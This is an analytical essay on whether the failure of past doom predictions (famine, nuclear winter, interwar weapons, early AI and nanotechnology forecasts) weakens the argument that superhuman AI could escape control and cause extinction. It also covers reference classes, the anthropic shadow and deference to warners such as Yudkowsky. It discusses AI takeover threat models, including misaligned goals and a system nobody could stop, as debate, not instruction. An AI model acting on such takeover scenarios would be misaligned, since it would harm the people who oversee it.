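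The comparison with a drug may also mislead about how the hazard changes as AI becomes more capable. Surviving 500 milligrams doesn't usually prepare a patient's body to survive 1,000, but people may well learn from one generation of AI how to control the next, and they can use older systems to watch newer ones, as Kraus suggests. If they learn fast enough, the hazard could rise for a while and then level off or fall, even as the systems become more capable. People might also stop building more capable systems before reaching the level that would cause a catastrophe.

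The third premise of the unknown-route argument concerns systems that could get their way against human resistance. The hazard curve for the catastrophe it describes therefore stays close to zero for every weaker system and jumps once people build a strong enough one. If that is right, *h* was low for nearly any disaster someone might have predicted for the early 2020s, and the absence of such disasters weakens the argument only slightly. But the record can't support the jump either, so the argument must rest entirely on its premises.

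A long enough record without catastrophe should persuade even someone who accepts the unknown-route argument. A man who is alive at 90 gives us little reason to think he is immortal, but if he is still alive at 150, the theory that he ages like everyone else is probably wrong. The record only starts to count against the unknown-route argument once superhuman AI exists, but if the risk then jumps as much as the argument's supporters expect, even one or two steps without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against it.

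### When a warning is worth giving

Whether a person should take precautions depends on how likely they believe a disaster is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that missing a disaster does 99 times as much harm as raising a false alarm, and that a timely warning would prevent all the harm from the disaster. Let *p* be the chance of the disaster, and count the harm of a false alarm as 1. The expected harm is 99 × *p* from staying silent and 1 − *p* from warning, because the alarm is false whenever the disaster wasn't coming. These are equal when *p* is 1%, so anyone who thinks the chance is higher than that should warn.

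Someone who follows this policy will usually look foolish. Of 100 warnings issued at the threshold, about 99 will be false, yet issuing them will still have led to smaller losses than staying silent. Warnings issued at higher probabilities will come true more often, so the overall share of false alarms will be below 99%, but it could easily be 90%.

A miss can lower a belief without changing what anyone ought to do. When Carla's probability falls from 30% to 16%, a precaution that is worth taking at 1% is still worth taking, but one that is worth taking only above 20% no longer is. A safety test of the kind that SB 1047 would have required is cheap, so it is worth doing even at a low probability. A long halt to AI development would delay medicines and other benefits, and might let a country that didn't stop take the lead, so it is worthwhile only at a higher probability. People who agree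 about the probability can still disagree about the halt because they weigh those losses differently.

The calculation also becomes less helpful as the stakes become more extreme. If someone considers extinction a billion times worse than a false alarm, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is enough to justify a warning. No realistic record of misses could lower their estimate below that, so the false-alarm argument would be irrelevant to precautions. But the same reasoning would justify precautions against almost any imaginable disaster, and nobody can take them all. Choosing among them depends on whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 0.0001%, so the evidence from misses matters again.

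### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service has faced this trade-off for decades. Its forecasters count a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the stated area while the warning is in effect. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official goal allows up to 71% of warnings to be false alarms, and that the service met this goal in nine of the twelve years examined. An agency that accepts this rate must consider a missed tornado more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

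In the same period the service kept missing its other two goals, which are to warn of at least 72% of tornadoes and to give an average of 13 minutes' notice. Bewley and colleagues could not establish why. Earlier research suggests that after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the disaster in Joplin, Missouri, forecasters wanted stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They issued fewer false alarms, but more tornadoes arrived without any warning, and people had less time to take shelter. If that explanation is right, forecasters missed more tornadoes because they were trying to avoid false alarms.

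False alarms might also do harm by making people ignore later warnings, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of severe storms about what they had done when they heard the warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or do anything else to protect themselves. Yet respondents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were in their area. Nearly 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. The researchers urge "significant caution" about the result.

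The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. Trainor and colleagues put the increase in Simmons and Sutter's work at 29% to 40%. This is a serious effect, but casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual rate of false alarms and whether people protected themselves. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. Demuth, Lazrus and Morss describe the research as mixed, and cite work by Michael Lindell and others that found false alarms had no effect on people's intention to shelter.

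If false alarms do make people less attentive to warnings, that effect should be counted as part of the harm a false alarm does. In the earlier example, tripling that harm would raise the threshold for a warning from 1% to about 3%. That is a reason to warn somewhat less often, but not to wait until disaster is probable. The public may also be more forgiving than forecasters fear. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed distinguished, without being asked to, between an alarm that had been reasonable at the time and one that had no good basis.

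The United States has about 1,400 tornadoes a year, so anyone can check that a fair share of tornado warnings come true. No warning of an AI catastrophe has come true, and how much that counts against the warnings depends on how confident the people who made them were. If 20 independent warnings each had a 1% chance of coming true, there was an 82% chance that none would. If each had a 50% chance, the probability of 20 misses in a row was about one in a million.

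## Which past predictions are comparable

Warnings about AI are too few and too recent to yield a failure rate, so critics often use the rate for older fears, such as those of trains, famine and the atomic bomb. These older fears serve as a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a given way. The estimate for AI depends heavily on which reference class a person picks.

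### One case, many classes

Suppose a life insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old woman is to reach 90. She smokes, runs marathons and had four grandparents who lived past 95. The insurer could use the survival rate for all women her age, for smokers or for marathon runners, and each rate would be different. It could also count only women who share all her traits, but every added trait leaves fewer women to count. If the class matched her exactly, she would be its only member, and the insurer couldn't calculate a survival rate because her outcome isn't known yet.

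Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Death records give a rate for every class but don't show which class is the right one. Many philosophers saw this as a flaw in the frequentist theory, which defines a probability as the share of cases in a class that turn out a certain way. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival theories have the same problem unless they are too empty to guide anyone's beliefs. He solves part of it by treating every probability as a probability given some description. The woman's chance of reaching 90 given that she smokes and her chance given that she runs marathons can then both be correct. But Hájek concedes that someone still has to decide which of the two to rely on, as the insurer does here.

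The unknown-route argument belongs to many reference classes, and their track records differ. It predicts human extinction, and no such prediction has come true. It warns about a new technology, and some such warnings have been right. It is also a claim about what happens when something more capable arrives, and many species died out after humans arrived.

### Trains, electric light and coffee

The widest class contains every fear about a new technology. For his history of technological doom in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor looked for popular fears that technology would end civilisation and found almost none before 1914. Trains, mass production and electric light changed city life quickly from about the 1860s. People argued about progress, but the public did not expect it to destroy them. The closest fear was the "coal question", a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out and industry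 would stop.

People did fear railways, but mostly for smaller harms. Fears about trains and electric light hardly belong in a comparison limited to predictions of catastrophe. The comparison could include every fear, but then we could learn little about catastrophe from most of the cases.

The argument that "people feared coffee too" relies on the same wide class. In his post about the coffee panic, Alexander considers what the argument might rest on. It might rest on a rule that new technologies turn out fine, but people make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. It might also rest on the fact that the world has never ended. But people who feared overpopulation mostly predicted that many people would die, not everyone, and disasters on that scale do happen. Alexander's examples are the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

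Alexander then considers whether the coffee example is a reason for humility, since a fear that seems reasonable may still be wrong. He had once liked a similar argument from the other side, made by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, so nobody should be sure that superhuman AI is impossible. Alexander decides that both arguments are weak because one example can refute only a person who is completely certain, and few people on either side are.

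The coffee panic may be meant as one example from a longer list of groundless panics, including those over marijuana and violent video games. This seems the most promising version of the argument, because it appeals to a reference class. But people have also taken some dangers seriously too late, and Alexander's examples include OxyContin and al-Qaeda. A critic would have to show that groundless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so.

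Alexander also asks whether coffee could be one small piece of evidence among many, as good tanks are one small reason to expect a country to win a war. But a hand-picked example provides almost no evidence. He ends without finding a version of the argument that works.

Some people reply that the old warnings were often partly right. Kings feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander notes that people organised in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. Power looms put hand weavers out of work. Books probably made people worse at reciting long poems from memory. The worriers foresaw the change, but they overestimated the damage or missed the benefits.

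This reply defends the reputation of past worriers better than it supports the unknown-route argument. If warnings tend to be right about the change but wrong about the ruin, someone who hears that AI will transform the world and then kill everyone should find the transformation more believable than the extinction.

### Famine, scarcity and nuclear winter

A narrower class contains only predictions that civilisation would collapse. The standard example is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that population growth would bring mass starvation and collapse within the 1970s. He stated a harm and a deadline, and the collapse didn't come, so this counts as a missed prediction.

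*The Limits to Growth* (1972) argued that industry would use up its raw materials and poison the world with its waste. Palladium reports that the book carefully presents its model as only a model, and that activists and journalists tend to drop such caveats. That makes the book an illustrative scenario, though many readers took it for a forecast.

Shortages and pollution get worse gradually and visibly, so people have time to respond. Farmers grew more food, industry found more metals and fuel, and during the 1970s most wealthy countries made factories clean up their waste. Some of these predictions were therefore warnings that led people to prevent the harm.

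Whether these cases resemble AI depends on how the danger would develop. If AI systems caused small accidents first and larger ones later, people could respond as they did to smog. The unknown-route argument concerns a system that nobody could stop once it was strong enough, and the system's makers might get little warning before then. A critic who cites Ehrlich also has to argue that the danger from AI would grow slowly enough for people to react.

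Nuclear winter is harder to classify. In the 1980s, scientists argued that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and starve billions of people. They were predicting the effects of a large nuclear war, so a decade without one could not prove them wrong.

Palladium instead cites the 1991 Gulf War, when soot from burning oil wells did not rise as high as predicted, and the 2017 Canadian wildfires, whose smoke reached the stratosphere but cleared much faster than the models implied. Some climate scientists still defend the theory of nuclear winter. Even if they are wrong, that prediction and the failed famine predictions aren't fully separate failures, because Ehrlich was also a chief organiser of the nuclear winter campaign.

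### The interwar fear of an unnamed weapon

The closest precedent for the unknown-route argument is the widespread interwar belief that future weapons would end civilisation. It spread quickly after 1918. Baldwin expected bombers to do it, as did Clement Attlee, later prime minister, who wanted international control of civil aviation. But Palladium finds that most people who shared the fear reasoned as Rickard did, from the general trend. In the same parliamentary debate as Baldwin, Frederick Seymour Cocks warned of an arms race by land, sea and air, followed by war "until civilisation cracks beneath the strain".

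They reasoned that weapons keep getting more destructive and nations keep fighting, so some future war will be too destructive for civilisation to survive. This resembles the unknown-route argument, which also predicts ruin from growing power without naming the means or the date. But Rickard was less confident. He asked whether people would reform, whereas the conclusion of the unknown-route argument is that catastrophe is likely.

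Critics can read the Second World War as a fair test that the argument failed. The predicted great war came, along with new weapons, including the atomic bomb, which was more destructive than bombers or poison gas. The League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, had not kept the peace, so nobody can claim that prevention saved civilisation from that war.

About 7% of Europe's people died in the Second World War, and nearer 40% in the worst-hit regions. By Palladium's estimate, new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused probably less than a tenth of the deaths, while bullets and artillery shells caused most of them. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took about a decade to pass their pre-war populations. On this reading, intelligent people correctly saw that destructive power was growing, but overestimated what it would do and underestimated how well societies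 recover. People who fear superhuman AI may be making the same mistakes.

Defenders can answer that the war ended before it could test the prediction. Only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, and it used two. The war showed the damage that bombers and artillery do to a civilisation, but not what thousands of nuclear warheads would do. It also supported Rickard on one important point, because a critic who had dismissed him for failing to name a workable weapon would have been wrong about what was coming. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but nobody in 1932 could have explained how to build one, because Szilard did not think of the chain reaction until 1933.

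The years since 1945 help decide between these readings. Some thinkers left the war more convinced that weapons would end civilisation. If they put the risk at 3% a year, the chance of surviving the next 80 years was about 9%, so civilisation's survival should have made them much less sure. At 1% a year the chance is 45%, and at 0.1% it is 92%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that the end was close, but only weak evidence against a small yearly risk. Deterrence and treaties may also have lowered the risk in this period, though they cannot explain the outcome of the Second World War.

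The cause of the destruction also differs. People controlled the bombers and the atomic bombs, and they stopped using them when the other side surrendered. Most rulers also wanted something left to rule. The unknown-route argument's second premise is that superhuman AI would probably have goals its makers did not intend, and human survival might not matter to those goals. If so, nothing would make the system stop where the Allies stopped in 1945. If the premise is false and AI remains a tool that people control, the interwar fear is a very good comparison. So a critic can use this precedent to show that people jump too easily from growing power to the end of civilisation, but not to dispute the second premise.

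### Warnings about AI alone

The search for missed predictions found very few warnings about AI that stated both a harm and a deadline. These warnings share a subject with the unknown-route argument, but they concerned systems much weaker than superhuman AI. AI researchers have a longer record of predicting that general intelligence was close, followed by slumps in funding and interest known as AI winters. Those failed predictions are relevant to when superhuman AI will arrive, but not to what it would do.

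Records of actual accidents are no easier to use as a comparison. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to estimate the chance of AI killing 8 billion people from a database of incidents going back to 1982. He counted at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and fewer than ten by most reasonable definitions. When he extended a statistical curve from these incidents to the whole human population, the estimated risk for a single year was higher than the risk from all AI companies since 1982 combined. He attributes this to the curve's poor fit and considers this class of incidents uninformative about extinction. The low count does show that older AI systems seldom killed people.

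### When something more capable arrives

One can ask how often a feared event has occurred in similar circumstances, rather than how often people's predictions come true. Many people who worry about AI compare humanity's future to the situation of gorillas, whose fate now depends on human decisions. Freitas-Groff tries to turn this comparison into a rate. About half of all large animal species died out in the tens of thousands of years after humans spread around the world. But humans are only one intelligent species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the arrival of any other ape. The rate therefore depends on which species count as intelligent newcomers.

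| Which newcomers count | Share of large animal species lost per newcomer |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| All 8 great ape species | 6.25% |
| All 450 primate species | 0.11% |

All three rows describe the same extinctions. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would differ from people as people differ from chimpanzees will prefer the first row, and someone who thinks human dominance was a fluke will prefer the last. Freitas-Groff cites a related point by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring control, so anyone who compares AI with humans may be assuming part of what they are trying to show.

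People have also displaced other people. Freitas-Groff considered including the decline of indigenous peoples, using a forecast that 90% of minority languages would disappear. He left it out because much of that loss happens when a group joins a larger society rather than dying out. That reason is sound if the question is whether everyone dies, but weaker if it is whether people lose control of their future, since that can happen to a group whose members survive.

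Estimates of risk based on past inventions also depend on how the cases are counted. Freitas-Groff listed technologies that might once have seemed able to cause extinction, then applied a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* harmless cases, the formula gives a chance of 1/(2 + 2*n*) for the next. It gave a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years of the next invention when he grouped the inventions into what works out as ten broad categories, and 0.5% when he counted them singly, which makes about 91. Surviving ten categories also doesn't rule out a high risk from each. If each had carried a 37% chance of ending humanity, there would still have been a 1% chance of surviving them all.

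Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference class. He also estimates that AI might control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people. He thinks these figures justify concern, but most of his classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom. MIRI's figure of 90% or more therefore has to come from its premises, because no ordinary base rate is nearly as high.

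Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other with a new class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. He weights the classes by his own judgement and says that no one should treat his figures as final.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

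Predictions of human extinction differ from other predictions because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, point out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. If so, it is unclear what anyone can learn from every past prediction of human extinction having been wrong.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, uses a simple model to show how survivors might underestimate a risk. Suppose that over some long period a catastrophe has a 50% chance of striking each of 100 planets, and that life survives such a catastrophe one time in ten. Fifty planets escape. The catastrophe strikes the other fifty, and life survives on five of them. Observers can therefore exist on 55 planets, and only five of those, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers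 who took 9% for the true risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5. If *P* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of surviving one, the factor is:

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

As *Q* approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the probability of disasters that would leave no observers. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that would leave nobody alive to see them.

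Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He describes a man who finds ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet and notices that none has had a fatal heart attack. This proves nothing about the diet, because the man went looking for people who were still alive. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet and all ten had reached 100, their survival would have been good evidence for it. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is informative too, even though nobody could have observed the alternative.

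His reasoning needs only a little mathematics. Suppose there have been *n* periods, with eruptions in *k* of them, and life survived every one. Let *p* be the unknown chance of an eruption in each period, and *q* the known chance that life survives an eruption. The probability of any particular history of this kind is:

*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *q*^*k*

The last part is the same whatever *p* is, so it doesn't affect the estimate of *p*. The rest is the formula for the probability of getting *k* heads in *n* coin tosses, so the best estimate of *p* is the observed frequency, *k*/*n*.

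Thomas accepts that survivors see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that a second effect cancels this one, because life seldom lasts long on a dangerous planet, which makes being alive evidence of low risk. Suppose life on Ćirković's planets has to survive twenty periods. If the chance of catastrophe in each period is 50%, life survives all twenty about once in 156,000 tries. If the chance is 9%, it survives 18% of the time. Observers who are alive after twenty periods should therefore strongly favour the lower figure.

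The dispute is about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence. Someone who assumes that observers would exist today, however high the risk was, learns nothing from having survived, but someone who thinks they might never have existed learns a great deal. Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, since humanity's survival should lower confidence in a theory that made it very unlikely.

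This disagreement matters little for AI. If Ćirković and his co-authors are right, the perfect failure record of extinction predictions has a likelihood ratio of 1, so critics can't use it as evidence. If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely kill the whole species, but it is still little evidence about AI, because no superhuman AI existed in any of those years.

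Nobody can use the anthropic shadow to excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters either. If famine had killed a billion people in the 1970s, billions of others could have recorded it. If war had wiped out European civilisation, as Baldwin expected, historians elsewhere could have written about it. People would have survived to see these predictions come true, so the failures count as evidence just as any other failed prediction does.

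### Whether any class is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction through AI has no usable reference class. A forecast from past cases is reliable only to the extent that their causes resemble those of the new case. Coin tosses are the easiest to forecast this way. Car accidents are a little less regular, and an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses. Political events are harder still. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could compare an exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction through AI far harder to forecast than even these events. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, because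 none shows whether people can build superhuman AI or would lose control of it.

People can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from data on thousands of small impacts, using a physical theory of how an asteroid's size relates to its frequency and damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern it. Without past cases or a theory, they say, a probability is only a guess. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero.

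If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI catastrophe has no suitable reference class, optimists can't rely on base rates either. "Doomsayers have always been wrong" generalizes from past cases, just as "cleverer species wipe out others" does. A critic who rejects the comparison with humans and gorillas as too unlike AI can't consistently rely on comparisons with coffee, famine and the Second World War.

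Narayanan and Kapoor don't make that mistake about the probability, but they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that uncertainty applies to this claim too, and asked how they could be confident in it. They separately argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, because governments need a justification the public can accept before limiting people's freedom. This is a claim about political legitimacy, so it could be correct even if the danger were large.

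Their conclusion may also be stronger than necessary. They grant that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative lessons. People can learn from the interwar record to ask who controls a weapon and who can stop using it, even if the record doesn't show whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

### Checks for a fair class

Anyone who still wants a rate should define the class of predictions before looking at the outcomes. They could, for example, take every published claim since 1900 in which someone who worked on a technology said that it would probably kill more than a million people within 50 years. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but choosing them in advance stops either side from adding cases because of how they turned out. If small changes to the cut-offs change the rate a lot, as they did with Freitas-Groff's primates, they should report the whole range.

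The cases should also share a causal mechanism with the new one, but the two sides often compare different mechanisms. Palladium attributes the predictions to a large public appetite for stories about technological doom, in which interest in each story tends to last 20 or 30 years. If that appetite produces the warnings, their number and popularity are little evidence of danger. But someone can believe a true claim for a bad reason, so this doesn't refute the premises of the unknown-route argument. To refute them, a critic needs cases that resemble AI in what would cause the harm, and the most important feature to match is a capable system that pursues goals nobody intended.

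Finally, the list has to include hits, meaning warnings that came true, and whoever compiles it should grade each warning against the harm it predicted. Ehrlich's prediction of famine would count as a miss, and early warnings that smoking causes lung cancer would count as hits. The fear of coffee houses would be partly right. Faults that were repaired, such as Y2K, would need a separate category, and Rickard's warning would still be open because it had no deadline.

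## A warner's record and an argument's merit

A critic can also look at the people who give the warnings. Suppose Dana tells a friend that 8,633 is not a prime number. If she adds that it equals 89 times 97, the friend can do the multiplication, and it no longer matters how often Dana has been wrong about numbers. If she says only that she has looked into it, the friend has to decide how far to trust her, so her record matters a great deal.

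Deference means believing something because someone else believes it, and it is usually sensible because nobody has time to check everything. A failed prediction gives Dana's friend a reason to defer to her less, but no reason to doubt the multiplication.

Most people who hold a view about the unknown-route argument have partly checked it and partly deferred to others. It is easy to see that the conclusion follows from the premises, but much harder to judge whether evolution is a good guide to how AI systems acquire goals. If the argument named a route, such as an artificial virus, a biologist could check some of the steps, including whether a laboratory would make the virus for an anonymous customer. Without a route there are fewer steps to check, so non-expert readers rely more on the judgement of whoever makes the argument. Critics are therefore right to ask about that person's record.

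### Penny Panic

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* works out how much trust a warner should lose after a missed prediction. Its example is a woman Alexander calls Penny Panic, who warns before each election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators. Suppose she puts the chance at 90% per term, while a listener puts it at 0.00001%. The listener thinks they are both equally likely to be right, so the listener averages the two estimates and gets 45%.

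The Republicans then win three elections, and democracy survives each time. That outcome had a one in a thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if Penny's figure was right, and was almost certain if the listener's was. By Bayes' rule, the listener's trust in Penny's figure falls from 50% to 0.1%, and their estimate for the next term becomes 0.1% of 90%, or 0.09%.

If Penny had said 2% each time, the same three elections would barely have counted against her. The table repeats the calculation for two probabilities in between.

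| Chance Penny gives each time | Trust in her figure after three quiet terms | Listener's estimate at the start | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 1% | 0.97% |
| 20% | 33.9% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 25% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 0.09% |

The penalty depends on how confident Penny was, not on how frightening her warning sounded. A critic who wants to discount a warner therefore needs to know what probability the warner gave, or at least how sure they seemed.

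Penny also answers the same question every time. If she had instead been wrong about elections and then warned about earthquakes, her election errors would count against the earthquake warning only if the same fault, such as a habit of expecting the worst, had caused both.

### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky has such a fault. Earlier that year, an essay by Yudkowsky known as "Death with Dignity" had treated human extinction through AI as almost certain, and it alarmed many readers. Garfinkel thought the essay contained few new arguments, so he took their alarm as a sign that they were deferring to Yudkowsky. Others replied that Yudkowsky had recently published hundreds of thousands of words of argument.

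Garfinkel had already criticised the arguments themselves in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. In his post, he considered only how much weight people who had not studied the subject closely should give Yudkowsky's estimate. He thought they should give it no more weight than the estimate of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the question. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middling single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

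The clearest miss on Garfinkel's list concerns nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", and he feared that people would then use it to destroy the world. According to Garfinkel, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which originally aimed to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone developed nanotechnology.

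A MIRI employee who compared the post with the original essay found that Yudkowsky had written most of the essay at 17. The essay calls deliberate misuse of nanotechnology a virtual certainty, which isn't quite the same as calling extinction certain. The date was a few years earlier than the one estimated by Eric Drexler, the field's main authority. Another line from 1999, quoted in the comments, is harder to excuse. It gives "nanowar, before 2015" as the most realistic estimate, which counts as a missed prediction.

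However, Yudkowsky gave no probability, and how much trust in him should fall depends on it. A listener who began with 50% trust in his figure, and otherwise thought a nanowar very unlikely, should have lowered that trust to 29% if "most realistic" meant 60%, or to 5% if it meant 95%.

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The original text is more hedged than Garfinkel's summary and calls the dates only a guess, though the MIRI employee still thought it overconfident. The team also announced a programming language called Flare, which was meant to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Gwern Branwen, a writer who followed the group at the time, says that almost no work went into it. Both episodes show the team misjudging how hard AI was to build, and neither involved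 a prediction of harm.

The rest of the list is more disputed. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement whose AI rewrites its own code and soon becomes vastly more capable, using little computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and today's systems need huge amounts of both. Garfinkel also says that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Yudkowsky's claim in the exchange Garfinkel quotes in a footnote is milder. Hanson had raised the number, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of a process that would first take some years.

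It is still unclear who won that debate. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project that tried to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, but Garfinkel considers Cyc a dead end. Branwen thinks recent AI, in which short, simple programs learn a wide range of tasks, looks much more like what Yudkowsky expected. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky on how gradual progress would be and how many groups would share in it, but badly wrong about how long it would take.

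Garfinkel's other examples are arguments that he thinks Yudkowsky found too convincing. In the early 2010s, for instance, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, and Garfinkel believes the case for it had large gaps at the time. A reader has to evaluate those arguments before deciding whether Yudkowsky overrated them, so these examples can't help someone who would rather rely on his record. Garfinkel later said he might drop the example about whether theorems on rational choice show how an AI will behave.

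### Youth, selection and successes

One commenter compared the nanotechnology essay with a teenager's school essay on communism. He recalled believing at school that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel answered that very few teenagers start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the current one, because in both a new technology soon kills everyone.

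Yudkowsky's early misses stay on his record even though he has disowned the work, because otherwise anyone could have a perfect record by disowning whatever turned out to be false. The important question is whether he changed how he makes predictions. He wrote a series of essays about his early mistakes, with titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". Garfinkel read them as explaining why Yudkowsky was slow to see the danger of AI, not why his dates were wrong. A commenter then found a later passage in which Yudkowsky seems to admit that the dates were wrong and to say what he had not yet learned about forecasting.

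Some evidence also suggests that Yudkowsky stopped expecting everything too soon. The MIRI employee suspects that by 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to arrive later than most people who worried about it did, and says that Yudkowsky thought computers would take longer to master Go than his colleague Carl Shulman did. This is one person's recollection, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that Yudkowsky always thinks the end is close.

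A more serious problem is how Garfinkel chose his examples. He openly called them cherry-picked, and later explained that they were the ones that came to mind after he had read old papers and mailing lists. He had first meant to say that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career, but decided that he couldn't defend this. Both clear misses come from the first few years of that career. A commenter compared the exercise to hiring an investigator to find everything bad that someone has ever done. The investigator will always find something, so the findings should lower our opinion of the person only if they are worse than we would have expected.

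Readers who believed that Yudkowsky's forecasts were exceptionally good should trust him less after seeing Garfinkel's list, because it is worse than they would have expected, but it changes very little for those who already thought him a bold thinker with a mixed record. Nobody can calculate his rate of misses from the list.

Several commenters objected that the post gave too little space to his greatest success, worrying about AI many years before most experts did. People who never say anything bold have no embarrassing predictions to find, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground.

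Garfinkel replied by imagining someone who, in 2020, gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and other people raise their estimates, but to far below 50%. The early warner noticed a neglected danger but may still have been far too confident about it. Another commenter added that a person who tends to expect doom will probably look harder for dangers than others do, so finding a real one doesn't show that they lack the tendency. This seems right. Yudkowsky's early concern is a good reason to take his ideas seriously, but a much weaker reason to adopt his probability estimate.

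Ngo thought that the exact number seldom matters in practice, but another commenter disagreed. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic would save humanity's future in only one case in 10,000, and hardly anyone should work on pandemics. If the chance is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its value. The 99.99% figure was second-hand, and others guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, but even at 95% the work would be only a tenth as valuable as at 50%.

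Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. His examples give a reader who relies on Yudkowsky's judgement some reason to lower a figure like 95%, but no reason to someone who reached that figure by examining the premises. Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference, and has written that humanity needs people who can work out the problem without his help.

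People can also easily count the same judgement twice. One commenter pointed out that Nate Soares, another very able researcher, holds nearly the same view as Yudkowsky. Someone else replied that MIRI would hardly have made Soares its director if he didn't. If ten people adopt a belief because they trust Yudkowsky, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond his own judgement. By the same reasoning, his missed predictions don't count against people who came to fear AI independently of him.

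### Lent authority

In Palladium, Landau-Taylor grants that when a popular story of doom drops the caveats of the careful work behind it and then turns out wrong, the careful argument may be almost as strong logically as before. But he thinks the public is partly right to lose faith in both, because the careful thinkers are generally happy to lend their authority to the popular version.

His most notorious example is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists first set in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight. A clock setting is neither a date nor a probability, so a year without nuclear war can't prove it wrong. Yet it gave people the impression that physicists had measured how close the world was to nuclear war. The decades since then are a good reason to trust physicists' sense of timing less, but not to doubt what they say about the effects of a warhead, which other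 people can check.

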